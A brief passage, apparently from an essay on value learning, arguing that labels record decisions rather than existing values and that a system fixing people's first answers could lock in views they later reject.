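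Someone then has to decide, and the label records that decision rather than a value people already had. People may disagree about who should decide and how to revise the old concept. They may also change their minds as they learn more, so a system that treated their first answer as a permanent anchor could lock in a view they would later reject.
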